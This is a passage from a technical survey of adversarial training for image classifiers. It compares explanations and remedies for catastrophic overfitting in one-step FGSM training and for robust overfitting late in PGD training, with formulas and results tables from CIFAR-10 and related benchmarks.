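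They also tested the variety explanation directly by running PGD-10 as usual during training, then pushing every pixel change to +8 or −8, which removed all intermediate values. Training didn't collapse, and it reached 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% for normal PGD-10 training. The changes therefore don't need to vary in size if the attack chooses their signs well.

Their own explanation was that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. For an image with d pixel values, the average squared length is

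$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 = d\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}\right)$$

With a step size α of 1.25ε, a typical pixel change is 0.89ε, or about 7/255. With α at 2ε, it is exactly ε, as in plain FGSM, which fits the collapse at a step of 16/255. FGSM's linear approximation of the loss is also more accurate for smaller perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with plain FGSM, using a step of 7/255 and no random start. With early stopping, this gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start, while the full step of 8/255 gave 36.35%.

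*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes instead that the random start helps training recover after a collapse. In its experiments, training with a random start collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. Plain FGSM training stayed robust despite several collapses when each was followed by a few batches of PGD training. A collapsed network can therefore be repaired, but usually not with FGSM alone.

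### Gradient alignment

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient of the loss is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds by comparing the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random nearby point:

$$A(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$$

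This gradient alignment is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. In a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, around epoch 23. In the same epoch, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the FGSM loss, so the one-step attack had been nearly as strong as PGD.

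Alignment is already high before training; it was 0.85 in the untrained ResNet-18. To see how a network loses it, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a small network with one convolutional layer and four filters. After the network collapsed, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise. A small random change to the image then switched many of the network's units on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

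Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for misalignment to the FGSM training loss:

$$L(\theta,\,x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}},\,y)+\lambda\,\big(1-A(\theta)\big)$$

The penalty weight λ was 0.2 at a budget of 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255. Training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM, because updating the weights requires differentiating a penalty that already contains a gradient. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, without early stopping.

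| Training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

The PGD-2 average of 9.92% has a standard deviation of 14 points because some runs collapsed and others didn't. A second attack step therefore doesn't rule out catastrophic overfitting at a large budget. At 8/255, GradAlign also outperformed the random start under AutoAttack, 44.54% to 42.80%.

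The experiment supports the alignment account because the collapse disappears when the penalty acts on alignment. It doesn't show why alignment falls. The pattern also differed on ImageNet. At a budget of 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs and ended at 0.1% robust accuracy, while plain FGSM kept 20.6%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat these runs, so chance may explain the reversal.

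### More noise and no clipping

If long perturbations caused the collapse, adding more noise should make it worse. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found the opposite. Their method, N-FGSM, adds random noise from a range usually twice as wide as the budget, takes a full FGSM step from there, and doesn't clip the result back to the budget:

$$x' = x+\eta+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y)\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-2\varepsilon,\,2\varepsilon)$$

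At a budget of 8/255, N-FGSM can change a pixel by up to 24/255. If the noise and the step are independent, a typical change is 1.53ε, or about 12/255, compared with 7/255 for FGSM with a random start. Yet N-FGSM training didn't collapse, even at large budgets. Shortening the step does help plain FGSM, but perturbation length can't be the whole explanation for collapse.

Clipping can cancel the FGSM step. Suppose the noise raises a pixel by 12 and the step raises it by another 8. Clipping reduces the total of 20 to 8, but it would also have reduced the noise alone to 8, so the gradient has no effect on this pixel. De Jorge and colleagues measured this loss of effective step size and found that clipping clearly lowered robustness, and that stronger noise made the drop larger.

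The N-FGSM paper describes the noise as data augmentation, meaning random variation in the training images, rather than part of the attack. The loss surface after N-FGSM training looked as smooth as after GradAlign training, so a loss of local linearity could still explain the collapse, even though perturbation length can't. N-FGSM also matched or beat GradAlign's robustness with a third of the computation. However, it adds a setting to tune, the width of the noise, which had to be larger for larger perturbation budgets.

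In these experiments, one-step training with the ordinary random start already failed at a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that it still worked at that budget. Both groups trained for 30 epochs with a cyclic learning rate. Because 8/255 is so close to the point of collapse, success at that budget is weak evidence that a method prevents collapse.

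### Fitting the size of the step

*SORA* (2026) examines the shape of the loss around an image after a collapse by varying the size of the FGSM step on a network trained with a fixed budget, such as 8/255. A robust network's accuracy should fall steadily as the step grows. The collapsed network's accuracy was low at 2/255 and high at 6/255. When the steps went in the reverse direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255.

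The paper calls this pattern epsilon overfitting. A large fixed step always lands at about the same distance from the image, so the network can lower its training loss by bending the class boundary around the point where the step lands. The network still misclassifies some images between the original and that point, and PGD finds them with smaller steps. This also fits the intermediate pixel changes that Wong and colleagues saw when they attacked a collapsed network.

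To detect the bending, the paper introduces a measure called PertAlign. It compares the gradient g at the randomly shifted image x + η with the gradient g′ after the attack step δ:

$$\mathrm{PertAlign}=\cos(g,g')=\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta+\delta,y)\big)$$

GradAlign compares gradients at the clean image and a random point, and needs extra computation for this. PertAlign uses gradients that training already produces: g comes from the attack, and g′ comes from the weight update if the backward pass continues as far as the image. For a small step α in direction v, one minus PertAlign is approximately

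$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\|h_{\perp g}\|^2,\qquad h=\frac{Hv}{\|g\|}$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image, and h⊥g is the part of h at right angles to g. PertAlign therefore falls when curvature turns the gradient in a new direction.

The training method, also called SORA, uses the same two gradients to choose the step size. It treats the loss along the attack direction as a parabola. If p is the sign of g, the slope in that direction is the sum of the absolute values of g before the step and p·g′ after it. A parabola's slope changes at a constant rate, so the two slopes give the position of the peak:

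$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-r},\qquad r=\frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

In the invented example from the theory section, a change δ adds δ − kδ² to the loss. The slope is 1 at the start and 1 − 2k after a full step of 1. With k = 1, the ratio r is −1 and the formula gives a step of 0.5. With k = 2, r is −3 and the step is 0.25. Both steps maximize the loss.

Real losses aren't parabolas, so SORA makes several adjustments. It replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and limits α* to twice the budget. It uses a running average of r from earlier batches, which saves an extra pass through the network. Each pixel then gets its own random step between 0 and α*. At a budget of 8/255, an average r of 0.5 gives a maximum step of about 10/255, and any average above 0.68 gives the maximum allowed, 16/255. Like N-FGSM, SORA doesn't clip the total change to the budget.

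On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at the limit for nearly the whole run, so the adaptive part of SORA had almost no effect, and SORA's success there must come from the random steps, the random start or the lack of clipping. On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, α* kept changing. Removing the adaptive step cut PGD-10 accuracy from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random step for each pixel left it at 45.35%. The PathMNIST results suggest that matching the step to the curvature of the loss helps more than varying it randomly.

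### Collapse as a kind of backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a network by adding a small pattern, the trigger, to some of its training images. The network works normally until the trigger appears, then gives the answer the attacker chose. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM can plant weak triggers by accident. If so, the network recognises a pattern for each class in the perturbations instead of resisting the attack, as in label leaking.

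To test the idea, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and penalised perturbations that resembled their class average. If the collapse depends on class patterns, this penalty should prevent it. The table shows the final results for this penalty and two other remedies from the same study, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
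|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 80.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| With penalty on class patterns | 73.34% | 33.99% | 14.76% |
| With an epoch of clean training after a collapse | 73.79% | 34.35% | 15.11% |
| With penalty on outlying weights | 74.84% | 36.21% | 15.70% |
| GradAlign | 70.86% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The penalty on class patterns did prevent the collapse. However, PGD-10 makes the rescued networks look more than twice as robust as AutoAttack does.

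Training on clean images is a standard way to remove a backdoor. It restored robust training here too, but Zhao and colleagues report that the collapse tends to return. Their more lasting remedy came from the observation that collapsed networks contain a few unusually large weights. It penalises each convolutional weight w according to its distance from the layer's average absolute weight w̄:

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{|w-\bar w|}{\bar w}-10\Big)\,|w-\bar w|$$

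The exponential factor is only 0.007 for a weight five times w̄ away from the average but 7.4 for one twelve times w̄ away, so the penalty acts almost entirely on extreme weights. All three runs with this penalty stayed stable, while an ordinary penalty on squared weights failed.

One measurement by Zhao and colleagues doesn't fit the trigger account well. If FGSM gave each class a fixed pattern, its perturbations within a class should be more alike than PGD's. They were less alike, although the network's predictions on the FGSM images were more alike. Zhao and colleagues suggest that PGD finds more meaningful directions, which would make its perturbations similar for another reason. They also suggest extracting the proposed triggers and using them to cause a collapse on purpose, but nobody has done this so far.

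All three of Zhao and colleagues' GradAlign runs collapsed, which also contradicts the 28.88% robust accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported at the same budget under a stronger PGD attack. The difference could come from the penalty weight, learning rate or training length. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw collapses when the penalty weight, λ, was too small.

### Weight drift that the training loss barely registers

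Most studies record robustness once per epoch, which is too seldom to show how a collapse unfolds. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved the weights every 100 batches. Pan also saved a running average of the weights, updated after each batch:

$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w+0.0005\,w$$

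After 100 batches, about 95% of this average still comes from older weights. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs. Within 100 batches, the current and averaged weights behaved very differently:

| Measure | Current weights, before | Current weights, 100 batches later | Averaged weights, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Cosine between training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

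The clean accuracy of the current weights rose from 73% to 80% in the same 100 batches. The averaged weights were robust only after Pan recomputed the batch normalisation statistics. With the old statistics, they did no better than chance.

Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones:

$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

At each point, Pan ran the training attack again and measured the training loss. The loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path and was no lower at the collapsed end than at the start. For pairs of weights saved after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% along the same path, with most of the drop beyond α = 0.6.

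This would explain why training doesn't correct itself. A gradient step with learning rate η moves the weights along a direction v by about −η⟨∇L, v⟩. If the loss L hardly changes along v, this movement is close to zero, and random variation between batches can move the weights far along v. Averaging the weights slows this drift because each new set of weights contributes very little to the average.

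The loss may be less flat than a 7.5% change makes it seem. Pan's recipe used label smoothing of 0.4, which assigns part of the target probability to wrong classes. Under the usual definition of label smoothing, the loss can't fall below about 1.44, and a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30. A 7.5% change in the loss is between an eighth and a fifth of the range between those two values.

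Pan's mathematical argument is also informal. It assumes that the drift has no preferred direction and that averaging cancels it. But if the weights drift freely, their average will eventually drift too. In 4 of the 11 earlier CIFAR-10 benchmark runs that Pan examined, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights. In the other 7, the averaged weights did not collapse before training ended.

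### Resetting to the averaged weights

If the average stays robust, training can return to it. Pan measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images after every epoch and applies this rule:

1. Record the best accuracy so far.
2. If the current accuracy is more than 8 points below it, replace the current weights with the averaged ones.
3. Wait at least three epochs before another reset, and allow at most five resets per run.

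The threshold of 8 points comes from earlier runs. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first abnormal epoch of every collapse was at least 9.6 points below. A reset can come too late to help. On one run, a threshold of 8 gave 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, after the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%.

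The rule fails with plain FGSM training, the method in which Pan measured the drift. Training with the rule ended at 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as the averaged weights achieve without resets. Pan attributes this to plain FGSM pushing the weights persistently in one direction, so that the average follows. With no limit on resets, the rule reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs, each time to a worse average.

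Pan therefore combined the rule with a different one-step method, whose loss penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The combined method needs three forward passes per update, and a run takes about half as long as PGD training. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none did with the rule, and those four runs averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

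The results for individual runs weaken the case for the rule. Only one of the four runs triggered any resets. Another run collapsed without the rule and survived with it, but no resets took place, so the rule can't have saved it. Pan notes that extra measurements during training can change the sequence of random numbers, and therefore which runs collapse. Four runs without a collapse are also statistically compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

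A control experiment provides better evidence. Pan reset the collapsing run to its averaged weights at epoch 18, without a detector, and the run reached 49.99%. Strengthening the usual penalty instead of resetting left it at 7.05%. The reset therefore rescued this run, provided that it happened in time.

### How the explanations fit together

The accounts describe different parts of the same event, and each has an experiment in its favour and a result that limits it.

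| Account | Supporting intervention | Result that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little variety in the perturbations | A random start delays the collapse | PGD training with only extreme pixel changes stays robust |
| Perturbations too long | A shorter FGSM step works | N-FGSM uses longer ones and doesn't collapse |
| Gradients misaligned within the budget | GradAlign prevents the collapse | GradAlign collapsed in Zhao and colleagues' runs |
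| Network fits a fixed step size | Adapting the step restores robustness on PathMNIST | The same PGD test with only extreme changes |
| Accidental backdoor | A penalty on class patterns prevents the collapse | FGSM perturbations within a class are less alike than PGD ones |
| Weight drift | A reset to averaged weights rescues a run | Resets fail with plain FGSM |

Misalignment, a poorly fitting step and weight drift can occur together. Drift can move the weights to a place where the loss around each image is strongly curved. FGSM then overshoots the worst perturbation, so the training loss stays low and training does little to move the weights back. A backdoor could form at the same time, because once FGSM's perturbations are no longer harmful, the network can use them as clues to the label.

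The limits in the table matter most for the strong version of the step-size account. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced PGD perturbations to the edge of the budget, every pixel change had the same size, yet the network remained robust. A fixed size therefore does not cause a collapse unless the direction also comes from a poor attack. This is consistent with *SORA*'s emphasis on curvature.

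The backdoor and drift accounts differ on what happens to the training loss. In the backdoor account, the network learns a useful shortcut, so its loss on FGSM examples should fall clearly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM accuracy jump from 43.5% to 86.7%, which suggests such a fall. Pan found that the training loss was no lower at the collapsed end of the path, although FGSM accuracy rose there too. Repeating Pan's measurement without label smoothing would help show whether collapsing lowers the loss or the network merely drifts.

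They also differ on where in the network to look. Zhao and colleagues think that outlying weights form most of the harmful pathway. Pan restored the blocks of weights that had changed most, which made up about a fifth of the total change by Pan's selection rule. PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. This suggests that the damage is spread across the network. But each block contains many ordinary weights as well as outliers, so restoring only the outliers would be a fairer test.

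### What to monitor during training

A typical training log records the training loss, accuracy on the attacked training images and perhaps clean validation accuracy. During a collapse, the loss hardly moves and both accuracies can rise, so someone reading the log could mistake the collapse for progress.

Testing with a short multi-step attack may not reveal the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under PGD-3 with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while PGD-10 accuracy collapsed. A gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy isn't a reliable warning either, since gaps of 15 points also occurred in healthy runs.

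Wong and colleagues recommended a five-step PGD test on a single training batch after each epoch. Training images are enough because catastrophic overfitting, unlike robust overfitting, destroys robustness on them too. The test can stop a failed run, but the model saved at that point may be poor. In their experiments, stopping plain FGSM training early gave 38.86% robust accuracy and cut clean accuracy from 85.18% to 71.14%.

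More frequent tests can detect the collapse while it is happening. In Pan's runs, robustness fell over about 75 batches. Before that, the cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. In the run that *SORA* reports, PertAlign and gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Of these warning signs, PertAlign takes the least compute because it needs no additional attack.

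A PGD-10 test on one batch takes about 11 pairs of forward and backward passes, while 50 FGSM updates take 100. Testing every 50 batches would add about 11% to training compute, and testing every 100 batches about 5.5%. A practical setup would track PertAlign on every batch, run PGD-10 on a fixed set of images every 50 or 100 batches, and keep both a recent checkpoint and averaged weights.

Even this can miss a failure. At the end of training, one of Pan's collapsed runs still had 59.2% PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images and a healthy cosine of 0.85, but its PGD-50 accuracy on the test images was only 25.6%. Pan found no validation measure that revealed the problem, so the final model still needs to be tested with a strong attack, such as AutoAttack, on images not used for training or model selection.

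## Learning rate, training length and loss of robustness late in training

PGD training with enough attack steps usually avoids the sudden collapse of one-step training, but it suffers from robust overfitting, a slower decline in robustness on test images late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this problem and measured it on several datasets in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Researchers often run ordinary training for as long as their compute allows, since extra epochs seldom harm test accuracy, but in adversarial training they have to choose when to stop.

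### The peak after the learning rate drops

Rice and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using PGD-10 with a budget of 8/255. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Soon after the first drop, accuracy under PGD-10 reached 56.8%. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although clean accuracy had risen from 86.1% to 86.6%. The table shows the same pattern on other data, with accuracy measured under PGD.

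| Data | Budget | Best epoch | Last five epochs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 points |

The ImageNet figure is the least certain. Rice and colleagues continued training a network that others had released, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of almost 9 points over the last five epochs.

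Smoother learning-rate schedules (linear, cosine, cyclic, and a 500-epoch run with many small reductions) all produced a lower peak in robust accuracy than the single large drop, and robust accuracy still declined afterwards. The size of the drop also affected the peak. With a smaller network, dropping the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 gave a peak of 53.3%, compared with 54.0% for a drop to 0.006 and 50.7% for a drop to 0.05.

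A large drop in the learning rate also makes the later decline in robustness worse. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) divided the learning rate at epoch 100 by factors from 1 to 20, and robust overfitting grew steadily with the factor. Researchers therefore have reason to prefer a large drop if they keep the best epoch and a small one if they keep the last.

### How it differs from catastrophic overfitting

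In one of Pan's runs with plain FGSM, PGD-10 accuracy collapsed from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. The CIFAR-10 network of Rice and colleagues lost 8.2 points to robust overfitting over nearly 100 epochs. The two failures also have different causes. A collapsed network has only learned to defeat a weak attack. In robust overfitting, the network keeps getting better at resisting the training attack on the training images, but this resistance doesn't carry over to new images. The PGD test that Wong and colleagues recommended therefore can't detect robust overfitting, because it uses a training batch.

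One-step training can suffer from both collapse and a slower decline in robustness. Rice and colleagues ran FGSM with a random start for 200 epochs. With a step size of 10/255, training eventually collapsed. With a step size of 7/255 it didn't, but PGD accuracy still declined from a peak of 46.3% to 40.2%. A 50-epoch run with a cyclic learning rate ended at 46.8%, close to the peak of the long run. Fewer epochs would have left the network undertrained, and more would have led to the same decline.

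### Early stopping and the apparent progress of later methods

Much of the reported gain of TRADES over PGD training came from when training stopped. TRADES reached a reported 56.6% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, with a schedule that ended soon after the learning rate dropped. When Rice and colleagues stopped ordinary PGD training at its best epoch, the same type of network reached 57.7% under the same attack. When they ran TRADES for longer, its accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.4% under their own, slightly stronger attack.

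The comparison chose both methods' best epochs on the test images, which favours them equally, and attacked the networks only with PGD. In later AutoAttack results, TRADES was 0.5 to 0.8 points ahead of PGD training when both stopped at their best epoch. So TRADES may have a small advantage, but a much smaller one than comparisons with fully trained PGD networks suggested.

Early stopping doesn't need the test images:

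1. Set aside 1,000 training images for validation.
2. After every epoch, attack them with PGD-10 and record the accuracy.
3. Keep the weights from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy.
4. Test those weights once on the test images, preferably with AutoAttack.

With this procedure, Rice and colleagues got 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, compared with 53.3% at the best epoch. The extra attacks add about 2% to the training computation. With only 1,000 validation images, the sampling error is about 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect the decline but too large to rank two good epochs reliably.

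Stopping early also sacrifices some clean accuracy. When Wang, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with PGD, clean accuracy was 81.6% at the most robust epoch and 84.7% at the end. A faster optimiser doesn't remove the need to stop early. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that networks trained with Muon, a recent alternative to stochastic gradient descent, gained robustness much faster in the first 15 epochs, but that several runs still overfitted later. It recommends the same kind of validation, using every type of attack that the network should resist.

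### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for the decline is a shortage of data, since adding 500,000 generated images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs almost eliminates it. But ordinary training on the same photographs hardly overfits, so the shortage must matter because of something the attack does. The generator learned only from those photographs, so its images added variety but no new photographs. They may work mainly by giving the network too much to memorise, which is consistent with the fall in robust accuracy on the training images as the number of generated images grew.

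Another explanation is sharp minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues (2020) moved a network's weights in random directions, attacked the images again at each point and measured the loss. The loss surface was flat until the best epoch, 103, and became sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened. The same relationship held across different training methods. However, the early-stopped network had the flattest surface but was not the most robust, because it had learned less from the training images. Memorising could cause the sharpness, rather than the other way round.

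Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, attribute the loss of robustness late in training to label noise. An attack can make a picture of a cat more ambiguous, but training still labels it "cat" with complete certainty. If the attack shifts 10% of the true label probability to other classes, the effect resembles having 10% wrong labels. To test this, they attacked 5,000 images once with a budget of 16/255, kept the altered images fixed and trained a network on them in the ordinary way. This network clearly overfitted, but networks trained on images with random noise as large as 80/255 did not, so altering the images causes overfitting only if it pushes them towards other classes.

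Other results are consistent with this account. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that memorising wrong labels raises error under attack much faster than clean error. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), robust overfitting is slight at a budget of 2/255 and more severe at larger ones, where attacks can distort an image more.

It is less clear that the hardest examples cause robust overfitting. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that they do, on the grounds that successful remedies all avoid fitting them closely. But *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) describes a more direct test, in which removing examples with a small loss eliminated robust overfitting and removing those with a large loss did not. Many of the small-loss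 examples had become easy during training, as the network grew more robust and the attack became weaker relative to it.

That finding fits the explanation of Wang, Li and colleagues, who describe an imbalance between the network and the attack. After the learning rate drops, the network can fit finer details of the attacked training images. If an attack adds faint dog-like patterns to a picture of a cat, the network memorises these patterns as signs of a cat. An attacker can then make the network mistake a real dog for a cat by strengthening patterns already in the dog picture.

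They tested several consequences of this idea. They saved training images that had fooled the network at epoch 60 and showed them to later versions of it. Without a drop in the learning rate, the later versions classified fewer than 25% of the images correctly, but with a drop they classified most correctly. Confusions also reversed as predicted. If attacks had often made the network mistake cats for dogs in the training images, it mistook more test dogs for cats after the drop. Robust overfitting was worst at a budget of about 10/255 and weaker at larger budgets, probably because the attack was too strong for the network to memorise its results. Under a simple version of the label account, overfitting would keep getting worse as the budget grew.

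Robust accuracy can also decline without a drop in the learning rate. On house numbers, it began to fall before any drop in a run that started at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1. Dong and colleagues saw the decline at a constant learning rate, and in a large network robust error began to improve again after about 1,000 epochs. A small network in the same experiment never overfitted. A low learning rate, a long run and a large network all make it easier to fit the training images closely, which may be what causes the decline. The label account would then explain why a close fit is harmful, and sharp minima would be one sign of such a fit.

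### Averaging and perturbing the weights

A running average of the weights, which Pan used to study collapses, is also a partial remedy for robust overfitting. Its main setting is τ, the share of the old average kept at each update, which was 0.9995 in those runs. The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − τ) updates. With τ = 0.999, that is about 1,000 updates, or ten epochs of CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 512 but only two and a half at 128. Copying τ from a recipe with a different batch size therefore changes how many epochs the average covers.

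Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, showed why weight averaging alone isn't enough. Old weights fade from the average, so once the current weights overfit, the average does too. Averaging works better if the current weights stay robust, so they used CutMix, which replaces part of each training image with a piece of another. With averaging, CutMix raised robust accuracy by about 3 points over the usual random cropping, under AutoAttack's two PGD attacks and another strong attack. Without averaging, it prevented the late decline in robust accuracy but didn't raise the peak, which is why earlier studies that changed only one setting had judged such augmentation useless.

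Wu and colleagues' adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the weights as well as the images. If ρ(w) is the average loss on attacked images, AWP looks for weights w that keep the loss low even after the worst small change v:

$$\min_w \max_v \; \rho(w+v),\qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|w_l\| \ \text{ for every layer } l$$

Each update has four steps:

1. Attack the images in the batch with PGD as usual.
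2. Take one gradient step on the weights in the direction that raises the loss on these images. Limit the change in each layer to a fraction γ of the size of its weights.
3. Compute the training gradient at the changed weights, w + v.
4. Remove v and apply the training gradient to the original weights.

AWP adds about 8% to the training time. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised the final accuracy under PGD-20 from 44.4% to 54.7%. Under AutoAttack, the best accuracy of a larger network rose from 52.6% to 54.0% with PGD training and from 53.1% to 56.2% with TRADES. Random weight changes of the same size as AWP's had almost no effect. AWP also adds a setting, γ, that has to be tuned. Values between 0.001 and 0.005 helped both methods, but at 0.02 the network resisted attacks less well even on the training images.

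Wang, Li and colleagues compared several remedies on a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs. PGD-20 accuracy on validation images determined the best epoch.

| Training | Clean, last epoch | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.67% | 47.51% | 42.31% |
| Weight averaging | 84.94% | 49.89% | 43.83% |
| Weight averaging and CutMix | 80.30% | 49.67% | 49.59% |
| Softer labels from earlier predictions | 82.59% | 50.12% | 49.09% |
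| AWP | 80.62% | 50.09% | 49.85% |
| ReBAT | 81.91% | 51.13% | 51.22% |

The softer labels come from *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), which traces robust overfitting to memorising labels that allow no uncertainty. Wang, Li and colleagues' own method, ReBAT, combines a smaller drop in the learning rate with a penalty for differences between the predictions of the current network and the averaged one.

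The effect of a remedy also depends on network size. CutMix didn't raise the peak robust accuracy of the averaged ResNet-18, but it raised a wide network's from 52.65% to 55.11%. The smaller network probably couldn't fit the harder images in 200 epochs. Extending training to 500 epochs raised final AutoAttack accuracy by 1.1 points for ReBAT with CutMix, but by only 0.1 points for averaging with CutMix.

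Another remedy reverses the usual attack schedule by making the training attack stronger than the test attack after the learning rate drops. With weight averaging, increasing the training perturbation budget from 8/255 to 12/255 at that point gave more than 57% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. Increasing it to 16/255 reduced robustness. Stronger training attacks also lowered clean accuracy.

### Generated training images

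Generated images raise robust accuracy more than any of these remedies. Rebuffi and colleagues used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images step by step, to make a million extra images for CIFAR-10. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) repeated this with a better generator. The generator learned from the original training images and produced five million new ones, each for a chosen class. An ordinary classifier scored them, and the researchers added the best-scoring fifth of each class to the training data. Each training batch contained 30% original and 70% generated images, and the PGD attack altered all of them as usual.

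With the same large network and a million generated images, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 64.20%, the result of Rebuffi and colleagues, to 65.54% in half as many epochs. The next table shows how the number of generated images affected a smaller network trained for 400 epochs. When there were more than one million generated images, Wang, Pang and colleagues kept all of them and raised the proportion of generated images in each batch to 80%.

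| Generated images | Best epoch | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The decline was almost gone with 200,000 images and disappeared with 500,000. Using more than a million images added little within 400 epochs. Image quality also mattered, as a million images from a five-step generator gave 57.78%, compared with 63.35% from a twenty-step one.

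### How generated images change the other settings

Once generated images remove robust overfitting, the best training length changes completely. An epoch here always means 50,000 images, however many are available.

| Generated images | Epochs | Best epoch | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 86 | 54.57% | 44.89% |
| None | 800 | 88 | 53.13% | 44.58% |
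| 20 million | 400 | 370 | 63.69% | 63.84% |
| 20 million | 800 | 755 | 65.66% | 65.63% |
| 20 million | 1,600 | 1,593 | 67.14% | 67.10% |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 2,358 | 67.31% | 67.30% |

Training beyond about 90 epochs was harmful without generated images, but with 20 million of them, accuracy was still rising slightly at 2,400 epochs and early stopping no longer made much difference. A 90-epoch test of the generated images would have missed most of their benefit.

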